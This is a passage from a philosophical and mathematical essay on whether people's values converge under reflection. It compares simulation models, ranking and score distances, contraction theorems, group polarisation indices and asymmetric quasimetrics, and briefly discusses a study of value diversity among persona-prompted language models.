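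### Communities that rarely agree

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a different model. Their agents sort 32 cases, each defined by yes-or-no answers about five features. An agent's principle consists of a centre case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features in which a case can differ from the centre and still be covered. With a tolerance of 0.2, for example, the principle covers the centre and the five cases that differ from it in one feature.

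Each agent considers one case at a time and has an intuition about whether to accept or reject some of them. If an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can move its centre, change its tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. She never reopens a case she has already sorted. Every agent always reaches an equilibrium, in which her principle covers all the cases she accepts and none that she rejects.

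The outcome measure is the number of different equilibria in a community of ten agents. The average is close to ten when the agents start with different principles. It is lower when they start with the same principle, but it rises with the number of cases they have intuitions about, because each conflict is another chance for them to diverge.

A smaller version with four features shows how this happens. Suppose two agents both have YYYN as their centre and a tolerance of 0.25, which allows one difference. They meet the case NYYY, which differs from the centre in two features, and both feel they should accept it. One moves her centre to NYYN and the other to YYYY. The changes are equally small and both cover the new case, but the agents now disagree about 6 of the 16 possible cases.

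Communities reached few equilibria only when their members shared nearly everything: the starting principle, the order of cases, the number of intuitions, the way of handling conflicts and a ranking of which features matter most. Agents who usually changed their tolerance agreed more often than those who usually moved the centre, because there are only four tolerances. But some became so strict that they accepted no cases. Systematic intuitions, such as accepting only cases with a certain feature, helped only when agents had few intuitions.

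### Why do the two models disagree?

Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against judging one model by the other, because the models represent different versions of reflection. Still, the differences may explain why one set of results looks more hopeful.

| | Freivogel | Baumgaertner and Lassiter |
|---|---|---|
| Value state | Accepted sentences and a theory | Sorted cases and a principle |
| What a person considers | All sentences at once | One case at a time |
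| Earlier judgements | Open to revision | Never reopened |
| Role of chance | Breaks ties | Case order, and how to resolve conflicts |
| Who counts | Those who reach full equilibrium | Everyone |
| Main measures | Several, for pairs and endpoints | Number of equilibria among ten agents |
| Interaction | None | None |

Some of the contrast comes from the measure, because counting equilibria treats any two different principles as equally far apart, as the discrete metric does. Suppose ten agents all have a tolerance of 0.8 but different centre cases. Each accepts every case except the opposite of her centre, so any two of them agree about 30 of the 32 cases, yet they count as ten equilibria. Two agents with opposite centres and a tolerance of 0.4 disagree about all 32 cases but count as only two equilibria.

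Baumgaertner and Lassiter tested for near agreement by checking, roughly, how often agents ended up with the same tolerance and with centres that differed in at most two features. They found that most didn't. But this test compares agents' principles rather than their verdicts, so it could miss a community that agrees about nearly every case. The share of cases that two agents sort differently would be a better measure.

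Freivogel's results would also look worse by their count. If ten people were each equally likely to reach any of 22 endpoints, they would reach about eight different ones on average. The true figure would be lower because some endpoints are reached from many more starting sets than others, but a community of ten could still look badly divided even though the model reduces 870 positions to 22.

The distance measure can't explain all the differences between the models' results, because the results also differ for people who start in the same place. In Freivogel's model, 77% of the starting sets that led to a full equilibrium led to only one, so two people who shared one of those sets and the same weights would be sure to agree. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, agents can share a starting principle, all their intuitions and the order of cases and still diverge.

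The rules for revision are the most likely reason. Comparing every possible theory at each step lets an agent abandon an unlucky early choice, which it can't do if it never reconsiders a case. Letting Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents reconsider old cases would test this explanation. Baumgaertner and Lassiter left this out to ensure that every agent reaches an equilibrium, so allowing it might prevent some agents from reaching one, even if it brought the others' views closer together.

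Freivogel's results also exclude many people who might have disagreed. Only 3,940 of his 13,000 pairs had a full equilibrium for both members, even though he chose the weights because they often produce such equilibria. In *Virtuously Circular* (2023), he tested many weights on ten random structures and looked at endpoints with the highest possible total. When fit had more weight than faithfulness, 74% of these endpoints were full equilibria on average, compared with 13% otherwise. The comparison therefore mostly leaves out people who hold firmly to their starting judgements, the very people critics have in mind when they say that reflective equilibrium preserves initial differences.

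### From seven sentences to real disagreements

It is hard to know how much of this applies to real moral views. The simulations use random sentences with no subject matter, so they leave out influences such as a shared aversion to cruelty or a common religious upbringing, which might give people more similar starting points than chance would. Real views also involve many more sentences. Freivogel mentions one detailed application of reflective equilibrium, to a precautionary principle, that would need more than a hundred sentences. That allows over 10⁴⁷ positions, far too many for a computer to search. He expects larger problems to produce more ties and more endpoints.

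Later work gives some reason for caution about extrapolating. Freivogel and Cacean compared how well four versions of the model reach consistency and full equilibrium. They found that the model's behaviour depends crucially on the number of sentences and the weights, and concluded that no general verdict on performance was possible. They did not study how far apart people end up.

Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, adapts the model to people with limited reasoning ability and requires less agreement. Rawls hoped that citizens with different religious and moral doctrines could each justify the same conception of justice from within their own doctrine. Only that shared conception has to match, so the relevant distance is a pseudometric that ignores the rest of each person's views. Rawls assumed that a citizen's doctrine must support the conception, not merely be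 compatible with it. Lohse's first results fit this assumption, but he regards them as a benchmark because the model is so idealised.

The simulated agents in Freivogel's model and in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model do not communicate with one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that sharing principles and verdicts would lead a community to agree much faster, as precedent does when judges have to follow earlier rulings. Freivogel thinks that people who discover they have reached drastically different equilibria should take this as a reason to reconsider, but he leaves open whether reconsidering would produce consensus or polarisation.

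## Can the choice of distance turn convergence into divergence?

It can, even with only two people and four options. The table collects the distances between Ana and Ben before and after reflection.

| | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny distance | 3 | 1 | narrower |
| Footrule | 4 | 2 | narrower |
| Random menu | 0.73 | 0.36 | narrower |
| Different favourites | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
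| Summed utility difference | 0.4 | 1.8 | wider |
| Correlation | 0.94 | −0.19 | wider |
| Regret from the other's favourite | 0.2 | 0.9 | wider |

The gap widens on every measure that uses the scores, but not on any that uses only the order. The scores matter more for finding a compromise. Before reflection, option b was worth 0.9 to each of them. After reflection, no option is worth more than 0.1 to both, and the best they can do on equal terms is to toss a coin between a and b, which is worth 0.55 to each.

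Some of the agreement within the table was inevitable. The footrule is always between one and two times the number of reversed pairs, so it must fall whenever the Kemeny distance drops to less than half its earlier value. Here the Kemeny distance dropped to a third. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) shows that the same limits hold for ballots that leave some candidates unranked, provided each of those candidates gets zero points.

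The ratio usually varies less than these limits allow. *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity* (2018) computed it for every ranking of ten items and found a standard deviation of only 0.14. A single value is hard to interpret because the two measures have different averages. In the same calculation, the Kemeny distance averaged 0.50 of its maximum and the footrule averaged 0.66. Two people at 0.6 on both measures are therefore further apart than the average random pair by the Kemeny distance but closer by the footrule.

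### When the choice can't matter

On a finite set of value states, whether someone settles doesn't depend on the metric. Let m be the smallest distance between any two different states. Anyone who comes within less than m of her limit has already reached it, so she settles only if she eventually stops changing. For the same reason, the gap between two people falls to zero only if they eventually share a value state. This result covers the 75 rankings of four options and positions on a fixed list of moral sentences. It doesn't cover pseudometrics. For example, if we compare only favourites, someone who reorders her second and third choices every year counts as settled. The result also doesn't help with Ana and Ben, whose gap changed without reaching zero.

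Lists of scores form an infinite set, but a similar result holds for distances that come from a norm. Skalse and colleagues rely on the fact that all norms on a finite-dimensional space are bilipschitz equivalent, so a sequence that converges under one norm converges to the same limit under every other. To see why, take all lists of four scores whose largest entry, ignoring signs, is 1. A norm varies continuously over these lists and is never zero on them. Because the lists form a closed and bounded set, the norm has a smallest and a largest value there, both positive. Every other nonzero list is a multiple of one of these, so its norm lies between the smallest value times its largest entry and the largest value times its largest entry, again ignoring signs.

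The constants are small for familiar norms. With four options, the straight-line distance lies between the largest single difference and the sum of the differences, and the sum is at most four times the largest difference. The summed difference between Ana and Ben grew by a factor of 4.5, which is more than four, so their gap must have widened on all three measures.

The result fails if there are infinitely many options. Suppose that each year a woman dreads one catastrophe, less likely than the one she dreaded the year before. She gives it a score of −1 and everything else 0. If we weight each difference in score by the catastrophe's probability, her values converge to indifference as these probabilities shrink towards zero. If we take the largest difference instead, her values stay exactly 1 away from indifference and don't converge.

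### What agreement about limits leaves open

Two metrics can give the same limits but different rates of convergence. For example, the square root of a metric is also a metric, because √(a + b) is never more than √a + √b, and it goes to zero exactly when the original does. But a gap that halves every year under the original metric shrinks by only about 29% a year under the square root, and a gap that doubles every year grows by only about 41%.

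Bilipschitz equivalence rules this out, because it keeps d₂ between ℓ × d₁ and u × d₁ for some fixed positive constants ℓ and u. If a gap doubles every year under d₁, then after t years the gap under d₂ is between two fixed multiples of 2ᵗ, so its average yearly growth factor also approaches 2. If a gap grows without bound under one distance, it does so under the other, and if the space has missing limits under one, it has them under the other.

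Two distances that agree about every limit can still disagree about whether a sequence without a limit is approaching a point missing from the space. The ordinary distance and the ratio-based distance agree about every limit among weights greater than zero. But for the man whose concern for family honour halves every year, the weights approach a missing limit, zero, only on the ordinary distance. On the ratio-based distance, each halving is a change of the same size, so the weights never settle towards any point.

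However, a gap can narrow under one distance but not under another that is bilipschitz equivalent to it, as the footrule and the Kemeny distance showed. This can't happen with a metric and its square root, because one rises whenever the other does. So bilipschitz equivalence and an increasing relation between two distances each guarantee something that the other doesn't.

The choice of distance can change the pattern of convergence as well as its speed. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, describe a random walk on the numbers from 0 to p − 1, arranged in a circle. At each step the walker doubles her number and adds −1, 0 or 1 at random, wrapping round the circle if the result falls outside the range. In the long run, every number is equally likely. For certain values of p, the total variation between her current probabilities and this even spread stays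 near 1 for a long time and then drops steeply to zero. Discrepancy, which here is the largest difference in probability over any arc of the circle, instead shrinks exponentially and gets close to zero sooner. It does so because the walker's possible positions soon spread round the circle, while total variation stays high because those positions are still a small share of all the numbers.

Moral reflection may not resemble this walk, but the example shows that measuring an unfinished process can mislead. An observer who used total variation and stopped too early would report no progress.

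### Three trajectories with two verdicts each

Suppose Yusuf's scores for a, b, c and d in year n, starting from year 3, are

1, 0.5 + (−1)ⁿ/n, 0.5, 0.

His score for b starts at 0.17, 0.75, 0.30, 0.67 and reaches 0.51 by year 100. The differences from the list 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 add up to 1/n, so his scores converge to that list. But he ranks b above c in even years and c above b in odd years. His ranking is always at Kemeny distance 1 from the previous year's ranking and 0.5 from the limit, where b and c tie.

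This can happen only when the limit contains a tie. If all the limiting scores differ by at least some amount g > 0, the ranking stops changing once every score is less than g/2 from its limit. But a ranking that stops changing doesn't guarantee that the scores converge. If Ana alternated forever between her scores before and after reflection, her scores would never settle even though her ranking stayed the same.

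The scores seem to describe Yusuf better, because he is becoming indifferent between b and c and loses less and less when he picks the wrong one. But this depends on a and d staying on the list. If the council offers only b and c, range normalisation turns his scores into 1 and 0 one year and 0 and 1 the next, so his normalised scores never converge either.

Whether credences converge can also depend on the distance. Suppose that in year n Zoe is certain of a theory that discounts future welfare at a rate of 1/n a year, and let the ground distance between two theories be the difference between their discount rates. The Wasserstein distance from her credences to certainty in a zero discount rate is 1/n, so by this measure she converges to the view that all generations count equally. The total variation distance is 1 every year, because she never has any credence in the zero rate.

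Gibbs and Su point out that this can happen on any infinite set where different points can be arbitrarily close. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) calls total variation "too crude" for such cases. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) shows that the difference is also useful in practice. In its example, one adjustable number determines how far a model's output is from its target. The Wasserstein distance falls steadily as that number approaches the right value, so a learning algorithm can find the value by reducing the distance, whereas total variation doesn't fall until the match is exact.

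Whether Zoe is approaching a zero rate depends on the ground distance. At a rate of 1%, a benefit in a thousand years counts for 0.005% of its full value. At 0.1% it counts for 37%, and at zero it counts in full. So for any fixed date, her view approaches the undiscounted one. But the weights of all future years add up to n + 1 at a rate of 1/n, and to infinity at a rate of zero. Someone who cares about an endless future could reasonably say that Zoe is no closer to a zero rate than when she began.

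The Wasserstein distance can also be the stricter of the two. Gibbs and Su cite an example in which a probability of 1/n sits at a distance of n from the rest. A person might grow more confident in one theory but in each year n give credence 1/n to a new, more extreme rival at ground distance n. Her total variation distance from certainty approaches zero, but her Wasserstein distance from it stays at n × 1/n = 1. This can't happen if the ground distances have an upper limit.

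The third trajectory is a gap that grows without bound. If d is a metric, so is d/(1 + d), which never reaches 1. (For the triangle inequality, split (a + b)/(1 + a + b) into a/(1 + a + b) and b/(1 + a + b). These parts are no larger than a/(1 + a) and b/(1 + b).) Suppose the distance between two communities doubles every decade:

| Decade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
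| d/(1 + d) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Both rows show a widening gap, and any sequence that converges under one metric converges to the same limit under the other. But the first row shows communities separating ever faster, while the second seems to show a disagreement levelling off. Many distances in use have a maximum, including total variation, the Pearson distance and the share of disputed pairs. A distance with a maximum cannot show people drifting apart without limit, so a plateau in it is weak evidence that a disagreement has stabilised.

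### Is reflection a contraction?

The strongest claim one could make about convergence is that reflection is a contraction. This means that there is a constant c below 1 such that one round of reflection, f, leaves any two people at most c times as far apart as before:

d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y).

Stefan Banach proved in his 1920 thesis that a contraction on a complete metric space (one with no missing limits) has exactly one fixed point, a position that f leaves unchanged. Every trajectory approaches this point, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least the factor c in each round. If reflection were a contraction, everyone would settle on the same values.

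The difficulty is a converse that Czesław Bessaga proved in 1959. Cobzaş (2015), in *Fixed points and completeness in metric and in generalized metric spaces*, gives the exact statement. Suppose a map f from any set to itself has exactly one fixed point, and applying f any number of times creates no others, so nobody who leaves a position ever returns to it. Then for any c between 0 and 1, some complete metric makes f a contraction with constant c, even though these conditions don't require anyone's position to get closer to any other.

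For example, let a number x measure how strongly someone supports the death penalty, with negative values for opposition and no limit in either direction. Suppose each round of reflection doubles x. The only fixed point is 0, and anyone who starts elsewhere never returns to an earlier position. Two people who start at 1 and −1 are at 1,024 and −1,024 after ten rounds, so the ordinary distance between them has grown from 2 to 2,048.

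Now let the distance between two different positions x and y be the larger of 1/|x| and 1/|y|, or just 1/|x| if y is 0. This is a metric, because any move to or from a nonzero position x covers a distance of at least 1/|x|, so no detour can be shorter than the direct route. It is also complete, because a sequence of positions that get arbitrarily close to each other must either stop changing or become ever more extreme, and in the second case it approaches 0 on this distance. Doubling x and y halves the distance between them, so reflection is a contraction. The same two people start 1 apart and end less than 0.001 apart. On this metric they are both converging on indifference, even though their opposite convictions get stronger every year.

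This distance is absurd as a measure of moral disagreement. It puts 1 and 1.001 a distance of 1 apart, but 1,000 and −1,000 only 0.001 apart. Yet it meets every condition for a metric, so we can exclude it only by deciding which values are close before looking at where reflection leads. The constant c isn't informative either, because using 1/|x|⁷ instead of 1/|x| lowers it from 1/2 to 1/128 without changing how anyone reflects.

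Without a metric justified beforehand, "reflection is a contraction" therefore means only that reflection has one fixed point and no cycles. This still rules out processes with several fixed points, since a contraction would have to bring two fixed points closer together while leaving both where they are. No metric could make a process like the one Freivogel simulated a contraction, because people with the same weights can settle at different equilibria. A pseudometric could, but only by placing all those equilibria at distance zero from each other.

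Some later converses tie the new metric to an existing one. Cobzaş reports a theorem by Solomon Leader about metrics that give sequences the same limits as a given metric d. There is such a metric that makes f a contraction if and only if f is continuous and, under d, every trajectory approaches the same fixed point, at a uniform rate for starting points near it. The doubling map fails this test. For maps that pass it, the claim of contraction does establish where people end up, but still not how fast they get there.

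The convergence rate carries over to d if the new metric is bilipschitz equivalent to d. After n rounds, the gap measured by d is then at most (u/ℓ) × cⁿ times the original gap. It may widen at first, by a factor of up to u/ℓ, but it must eventually shrink.

Mathematicians do have a good reason to choose a metric after the fact. In *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness*, Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017) study how many steps an algorithm needs to get close to its answer. They observe that Bessaga's metric "might not have any relation to" the distance of interest, and they prove a version for continuous maps that already converge, in which a small distance under the new metric guarantees an approximate answer under the original one. The new metric is a tool for proving something about the original. An argument about moral reflection could use a new metric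 in the same way, but only if we already trusted some original metric.

### From two people to a group

Claims about moral convergence usually concern many people, so we also have to decide how to combine the distances between them. Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, show that this choice can matter as much as the distance itself. They start from an existing index of agreement. This index is the absolute difference between the share of people who prefer one option and the share who prefer the other, averaged over all pairs of options.

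The index is 0 when half the group holds one ranking and half holds its reverse. It is also 0 when every possible ranking is equally common. Earlier researchers had used 1 minus this index as a measure of diversity and also as a measure of polarisation, but Faliszewski and colleagues argue that it measures only disagreement. Their two new indices are based on compromise rankings. Let κ₁ be the smallest possible total of everybody's Kemeny distances to a single compromise ranking. Let κ₂ be the smallest total when there are two compromise rankings and each person counts the distance to the nearer one, and so on for κ₃ and beyond. For N people and M pairs of options, the indices are

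- polarisation = 2(κ₁ − κ₂) / (N × M)
- diversity = (κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + … + κ_N/N) / (N × M)

Polarisation is high when one compromise suits hardly anyone but two compromises suit nearly everyone. Diversity is high when even several compromises leave many people unsatisfied.

The table shows an example small enough to work out by hand, in which six people rank three options. At first, each person holds a different one of the six possible rankings. The group then forms two camps of three, whose rankings are either opposite (a, b, c and c, b, a) or closer (a, b, c and b, c, a).

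| | All six rankings | Opposite camps | Closer camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two people | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Agreement | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Polarisation | 0.56 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Diversity | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If the group splits into opposite camps, the average distance doesn't change, though diversity falls and polarisation reaches its maximum. If it splits into the closer camps, the average distance falls and agreement rises, but polarisation rises too. Whether this counts as convergence depends on what the group needs to do. Two coherent camps may find it easier to strike a bargain than six people with six rankings, but a single policy will leave one camp dissatisfied.

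The polarisation index also depends on the number of options. For a group in which every ranking is equally common, it is 0.56 with three options, 0.232 with eight and about 0.024 with 500, so it can't be used to compare groups that ranked lists of different lengths. Faliszewski and colleagues tested their indices on 292 artificial elections with eight candidates. The higher an election scored on an index, the smaller its distance from the corresponding extreme case tended to be, with correlations stronger than −0.9. This gives the indices some support, although both the indices and the distances from the extreme cases are based on swap distances.

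The choice of group measure also changes conclusions about AI systems. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the identities of people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and asked them 223 questions from the World Values Survey. For each model, they compared the answers of the five resulting agents in two ways. Pairwise diversity is the average distance between two agents, as a percentage of the maximum. Structural diversity is the average length of the links in the shortest set of four that connects all five agents. If three agents gave identical answers and the other two shared a different set of answers at a distance of 1, pairwise diversity would be 0.6 and structural diversity only 0.25.

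| | Pairwise | Structural |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority answers | 44.07 | 39.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most diverse model | 36.12 | 29.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.44 | 22.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 27.42 | 23.93 |

All 18 models scored below the human figures on both measures, so that finding doesn't depend on which measure is used. But the models rank differently on each. Claude's agents are more diverse than Grok's by the pairwise measure and less diverse by the structural one.

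Xu and colleagues also measured alignment, or how close each agent's answers are to the majority answers in its assigned country. Across the 18 models, alignment had almost no correlation with pairwise diversity (−0.12, 95% interval −0.56 to 0.37). With so few models, a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

In another experiment, the agents saw one another's answers before answering again. Diversity fell in all six models tested, by 1.27 points on average, while alignment generally rose slightly. The agents moved closer to one another and also closer to the answers of five countries, even though those countries' answers are far apart.

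Xu and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards consensus, but a reduction in random variation could produce the same pattern. Their check on sampling randomness found distances of about 7 to 15 points from noise alone. Independent noise adds to the squared distance, so a true distance of 28.3 and a noise distance of 10 give a measured distance of 30. If seeing other answers halved the noise and changed nothing else, the measured distance would fall by 1.3 points to 28.7, and the average drop was about that size. Each agent would also be closer to its country's answers, on average, because its own answers had become less erratic.

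## Must the distance be the same from both sides?

Measures of agreement within a group usually start from a single distance for each pair of people, which exists only if the distance from one person to the other equals the distance back. The two distances were always equal for Ana and Ben, because their scores mirrored each other. The next example replaces Ben with Cleo, who shares his favourite but likes Ana's favourite almost as much.

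| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

If the council chooses b, Cleo's favourite, Ana loses 0.9. If it chooses a, Cleo loses 0.05. We can define the distance as the larger loss or the average of the two, or we can keep both numbers.

For Ana and Cleo, the larger loss is 0.9, the same as for Ana and Ben after reflection. But Ana and Cleo can agree on option a with almost no loss, while Ana and Ben can do no better on equal terms than toss a coin. The larger loss can also stay the same when someone changes their mind. If Ben came to value option a at 0.95, he would have Cleo's scores and his loss would fall from 0.9 to 0.05, but the larger loss would still be 0.9.

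The average, 0.475, does reflect Ben's change of mind. However, two people who would each lose 0.475 get the same figure, although neither of their favourites is a compromise with little loss. Averaging also adds a share of Ana's range to a share of Cleo's, as if the two were comparable. Rast warns in *Perspectival Disagreement* that a person's sense of how much better one thing is than another may not be comparable with anybody else's, even if it is definite for that person. Taking the larger of the two losses instead requires the same comparison.

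Keeping both losses avoids this problem, but then we can't rank every pair of people by how far apart they are. A pair with losses of 0.9 and 0.05 is neither closer nor further apart than a pair with losses of 0.5 and 0.5. And if one of a pair's losses falls while the other rises, we can't say whether the gap between them has narrowed.

The smaller loss violates the triangle inequality, although it is appealing as a measure of the smallest concession. It is 0.05 for Ana and Cleo and 0 for Cleo and Ben, who share a favourite, but 0.9 for Ana and Ben.

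### Disagreement from one person's standpoint

Rast looks for this kind of asymmetry in rankings alone, without any information about strength of preference. In his opening example, John ranks four dishes in the order salad, goulash, pizza, steak, and Mary ranks them in reverse. If only pizza and steak are left, the choice matters a good deal to Mary, because they are her two favourites, but little to John, who dislikes both. Rast calls this perspectival disagreement, and he wants to explain how two people can disagree about the importance of a choice.

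His measure is a weighted footrule, taken from one person's standpoint. It multiplies the number of places each option moves by a weight that depends on where that person ranks the option. With four options, the weights are 4 for the first choice, then 3, 2 and 1. Suppose John ranks a, b, c, d and Mary ranks c, a, b, d.

| | a | b | c | d | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places moved | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
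| John's weights | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Mary's weights | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 13 |

The distance between John and Mary is 11 by John's weights and 13 by Mary's. Option c moves furthest, from third in John's ranking to first in Mary's.

Oddly, in the example of the four dishes, the total is 20 from both sides when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Pizza and steak matter more to Mary, but salad and goulash matter more to John by the same amount, so the differences cancel. The asymmetry that motivates the account arises in a single choice, and a total over all the options can hide it. For example, Ana and Cleo are 7 apart from both sides because their rankings differ only in the order of the top two options, even though Ana stands to lose eighteen times as much as Cleo.

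Rast points out that the measure isn't a proper distance because it lacks symmetry. It also breaks the triangle inequality. The direct distance from Mary's ranking to John's is 13, but the route through a, c, b, d comes to 7 + 5 = 12. After the first step c is only in second place, so moving it again adds less to the total. Someone who changes her mind in stages, and weighs each stage by the ranking she has just reached, can therefore count less change than if she had weighed the whole change by her original ranking.

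Another version of the measure takes its weights from an observer's own ranking. Suppose one pair of politicians disagrees only about the order of a and b, and another pair only about the order of c and d. For an observer who ranks the options a, b, c, d, the first disagreement counts as 7 and the second as 3. For an observer with the reverse ranking, the first counts as 3 and the second as 7. The two observers have the same evidence but disagree about which pair is further apart, even though each observer's measure is symmetric between the politicians in a pair.

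Rast recommends his measure only where people care more about the top of their rankings and strength of preference is unknown or irrelevant. That seems right to me, and I think the example of the four dishes is a reason to limit its use further, to disagreements about particular choices.

### A landscape that changes as you cross it

Standpoint matters in another way when people assess value states themselves. In *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)*, Kovařík pictures value systems as points in a space, with similar ones close together. A person whose values are at x assigns a height f(x, y) to every value system y, including their own. If they had to adopt one of two value systems permanently, they would pick the one that is higher from where they now stand. As their values move from x to x′, they see a different landscape.

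People don't always rate their own position highest. Kovařík imagines Leela and Morty, who both eat meat but would prefer to be vegans. The heights below are invented to fit his description, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| | Meat-eater's values | Vegan's values |
|---|---|---|
| Leela before the change | 5 | 8 |
| Leela after | 2 | 9 |
| Morty before the change | 5 | 8 |
| Morty after | 7 | 4 |

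Leela and Morty both see becoming vegan as an improvement beforehand. Afterwards, Leela still does, but Morty regrets it. Conversely, a devout woman may dread losing her faith but be glad once she has lost it. A distance between the two value systems would be the same for Leela and Morty, even if they had been vegans who started eating meat.

These verdicts affect which values people can settle on. Kovařík calls a point stable if every small change from it looks like a loss, and an attractor if it draws in points from a larger area around it. The devout woman would refuse to move in either direction, so she could be stable with or without her faith. Morty would move in both directions, so if changing were easy, he could go back and forth forever, approving of each step as he took it. In value drift, someone is indifferent to each of many small changes that together take her far from where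 she began. The model allows her to be appalled, at the start, by the values she will end up with.

Grandis (2026) studies distances that can be negative, so that a step can bring a profit or a loss, in *Weighted Algebraic Topology, II (Real Valued Metrics)*. His simplest example is a mountain track, where the directed distance between two points is the change in altitude. Suppose a track starts at 100 metres, climbs to 400 and drops to 250. A walker ascends 300 metres and descends 150, for a net change of +150 metres. Walking back reverses the two figures, so the net change is −150 metres. Altitude is an example of a potential, a function that gives each point a single height. With a shared potential, whatever you gain by going from x to y you lose by coming back.

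Leela's judgements could come from such a potential, but Morty's couldn't, because he gains in both directions, and neither could the devout woman's, because she loses in both. People who describe moral change as progress up a single hill assume that no such cases exist, or that one of the two judgements is mistaken. We can't use Kovařík's model to decide which judgement to trust. He acknowledges that explaining how abolishing slavery differs from brainwashing requires more than the model, since in both cases people may approve of their new values once they have them.

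### Approaching a point from one side

A quasimetric is a distance that meets all the conditions for a metric except symmetry, such as cycling time in a hilly town. Lawvere (1973), in *Metric Spaces, Generalized Logic, and Closed Categories*, showed that much of the theory of metric spaces needs only the triangle inequality and the rule that the distance from a point to itself is zero. In a 2002 commentary, he wrote that there was compelling evidence that mathematicians had fixed the stricter definition "too hastily". He suggests thinking of distance informally as the work of moving one point to another, which need not be the same in both directions.

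Some asymmetric measures also fail the triangle inequality, so dropping the symmetry requirement isn't enough to admit them. These include the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Rast's weighted footrule and regret from the other person's favourite. With regret, for example, suppose Dora shares Ana's scores except that she gives b 0.95. Ana loses nothing if Dora chooses for her, and Dora loses 0.05 if Cleo chooses. But Ana loses 0.9 if Cleo chooses, which is more than the other two losses combined.

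A simple way to restore the triangle inequality is to define the distance from Ana to Cleo as the largest amount by which Cleo scores any option above Ana's score for it. This still gives 0.9 from Ana to Cleo and 0.05 from Cleo to Ana. On the 0 to 1 scale, the distance is never less than the regret, because Cleo gives her own favourite a 1, so Ana's loss from that option is exactly the amount by which Cleo scores it higher. The new distance satisfies the triangle inequality because, for each option, Cleo's score minus Ana's equals Cleo's minus Dora's plus Dora's minus Ana's. For example, the distances from Ana to Dora and from Dora to Cleo are 0.85 and 0.05, which add up to the 0.9 from Ana to Cleo. The distance from Cleo to Ben is zero, because he scores nothing higher than she does, while the distance from Ben to Cleo is 0.85. Lawvere's two rules allow a zero distance between people with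 different scores, but the strict definition of a quasimetric does not.

Whether a person's values settle can depend on the direction in which we measure distance. Consider again the man whose concern for family honour halves every year, and suppose that such a concern is easy to lose but hard to acquire. The distance to a lower weight is the size of the reduction, while the distance to any higher weight is 1. If the weights run from 0 to 1, this is a quasimetric. (Any route to a higher weight includes at least one rise, so its length is at least 1. A route to a lower weight either goes straight down or also includes a rise, so it is never shorter than the direct distance.) The distance from the man to zero concern shrinks towards 0, so he approaches zero concern if we measure in that direction. The distance from zero concern to the man is 1 every year, so he does not approach it if we measure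 the other way.

Narrowing also splits into two claims, one for each direction. With a metric, two people who approach the same limit always end up close to each other, but without symmetry this can fail. Suppose a second man's concern for honour falls to a third of its value each year, so that the distance from each man to zero concern shrinks to zero. The distance from the man with more concern to the man with less also shrinks to zero, but the distance back is always 1. The usual proof adds the distance from one person to the limit and the distance from the limit to the other, and here the second distance does not shrink to zero. A weaker guarantee still holds. If the distance from the first person to the limit and the distance from the limit to the second both shrink to zero, then so does the distance from the first to the second.

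Any quasimetric can be made symmetric by adding the two distances or by taking the larger. Lawvere advises that it is often better to wait until the end of a calculation to do this, because the asymmetry carries information. In the man's case, if we take the larger distance at the outset, any two different weights are exactly 1 apart, which is the discrete metric. He then never settles, and we can no longer see that his remaining journey is getting shorter.

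### What symmetry is worth

The best reason to keep symmetry is neutrality. If a mediator reports that two communities are 0.4 apart, neither can complain that the figure reflects the other's standpoint. With directed distances, someone has to decide which one to report, and an interested party will choose whichever suits its case. Symmetry also simplifies the mathematics. Ten people have 45 distances between them instead of 90, if A is close to B then B is equally close to A, and results such as Banach's theorem on contractions apply in their usual form.

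A rule can be neutral without giving equal numbers. Regret treats Ana and Cleo the same way, and if they swapped scores, their losses would swap too. The losses differ because Cleo likes Ana's favourite and Ana doesn't like Cleo's. Averaging the losses hides that difference. It also requires a common scale for the two people, as Rast's point about comparing utilities implies, and that scale may be much more contentious than the asymmetry.

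The argument from neutrality is even weaker for one person's change over time, because a person now and the same person after reflection aren't two parties to a dispute with equal standing. Yudkowsky's purpose requires the distance from the present person to the extrapolated wish, and the distance in the other direction can't replace it.

Kovařík's picture keeps similarity and desirability on separate axes, which suggests measuring them differently. Similarity can stay symmetric, which suits the question of whether people's values are becoming alike. Directed measures can cover the losses and verdicts that depend on a standpoint, such as who would lose from a compromise or who would consent to a change. I think this is better than using one number for both, although "Ana and Cleo have moved closer" will sometimes need a second clause to give the direction.

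## Does a distance survive a change in moral concepts?

Every distance so far compares two value states described using the same fixed list of options, values, theories or sentences. But people who reflect for years rarely keep the same list. They hear of options they had never considered. They decide that what they called lying is two different things, or that two things they kept apart are the same. Some stop believing in something their values were about, such as the soul, and have to work out what they care about if it doesn't exist.

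### New options

Suppose that Ana and Ben, while reflecting, hear of a fifth way to spend the public fund, option e, which is to give it away in cash. Ana now ranks the options e, a, b, c, d, and Ben ranks them b, a, c, d, e.

One fallback is to compare them only on the four options that were on the list both times. The Kemeny distance then falls from 3 to 1, as it did before, but the comparison leaves out their largest current disagreement.

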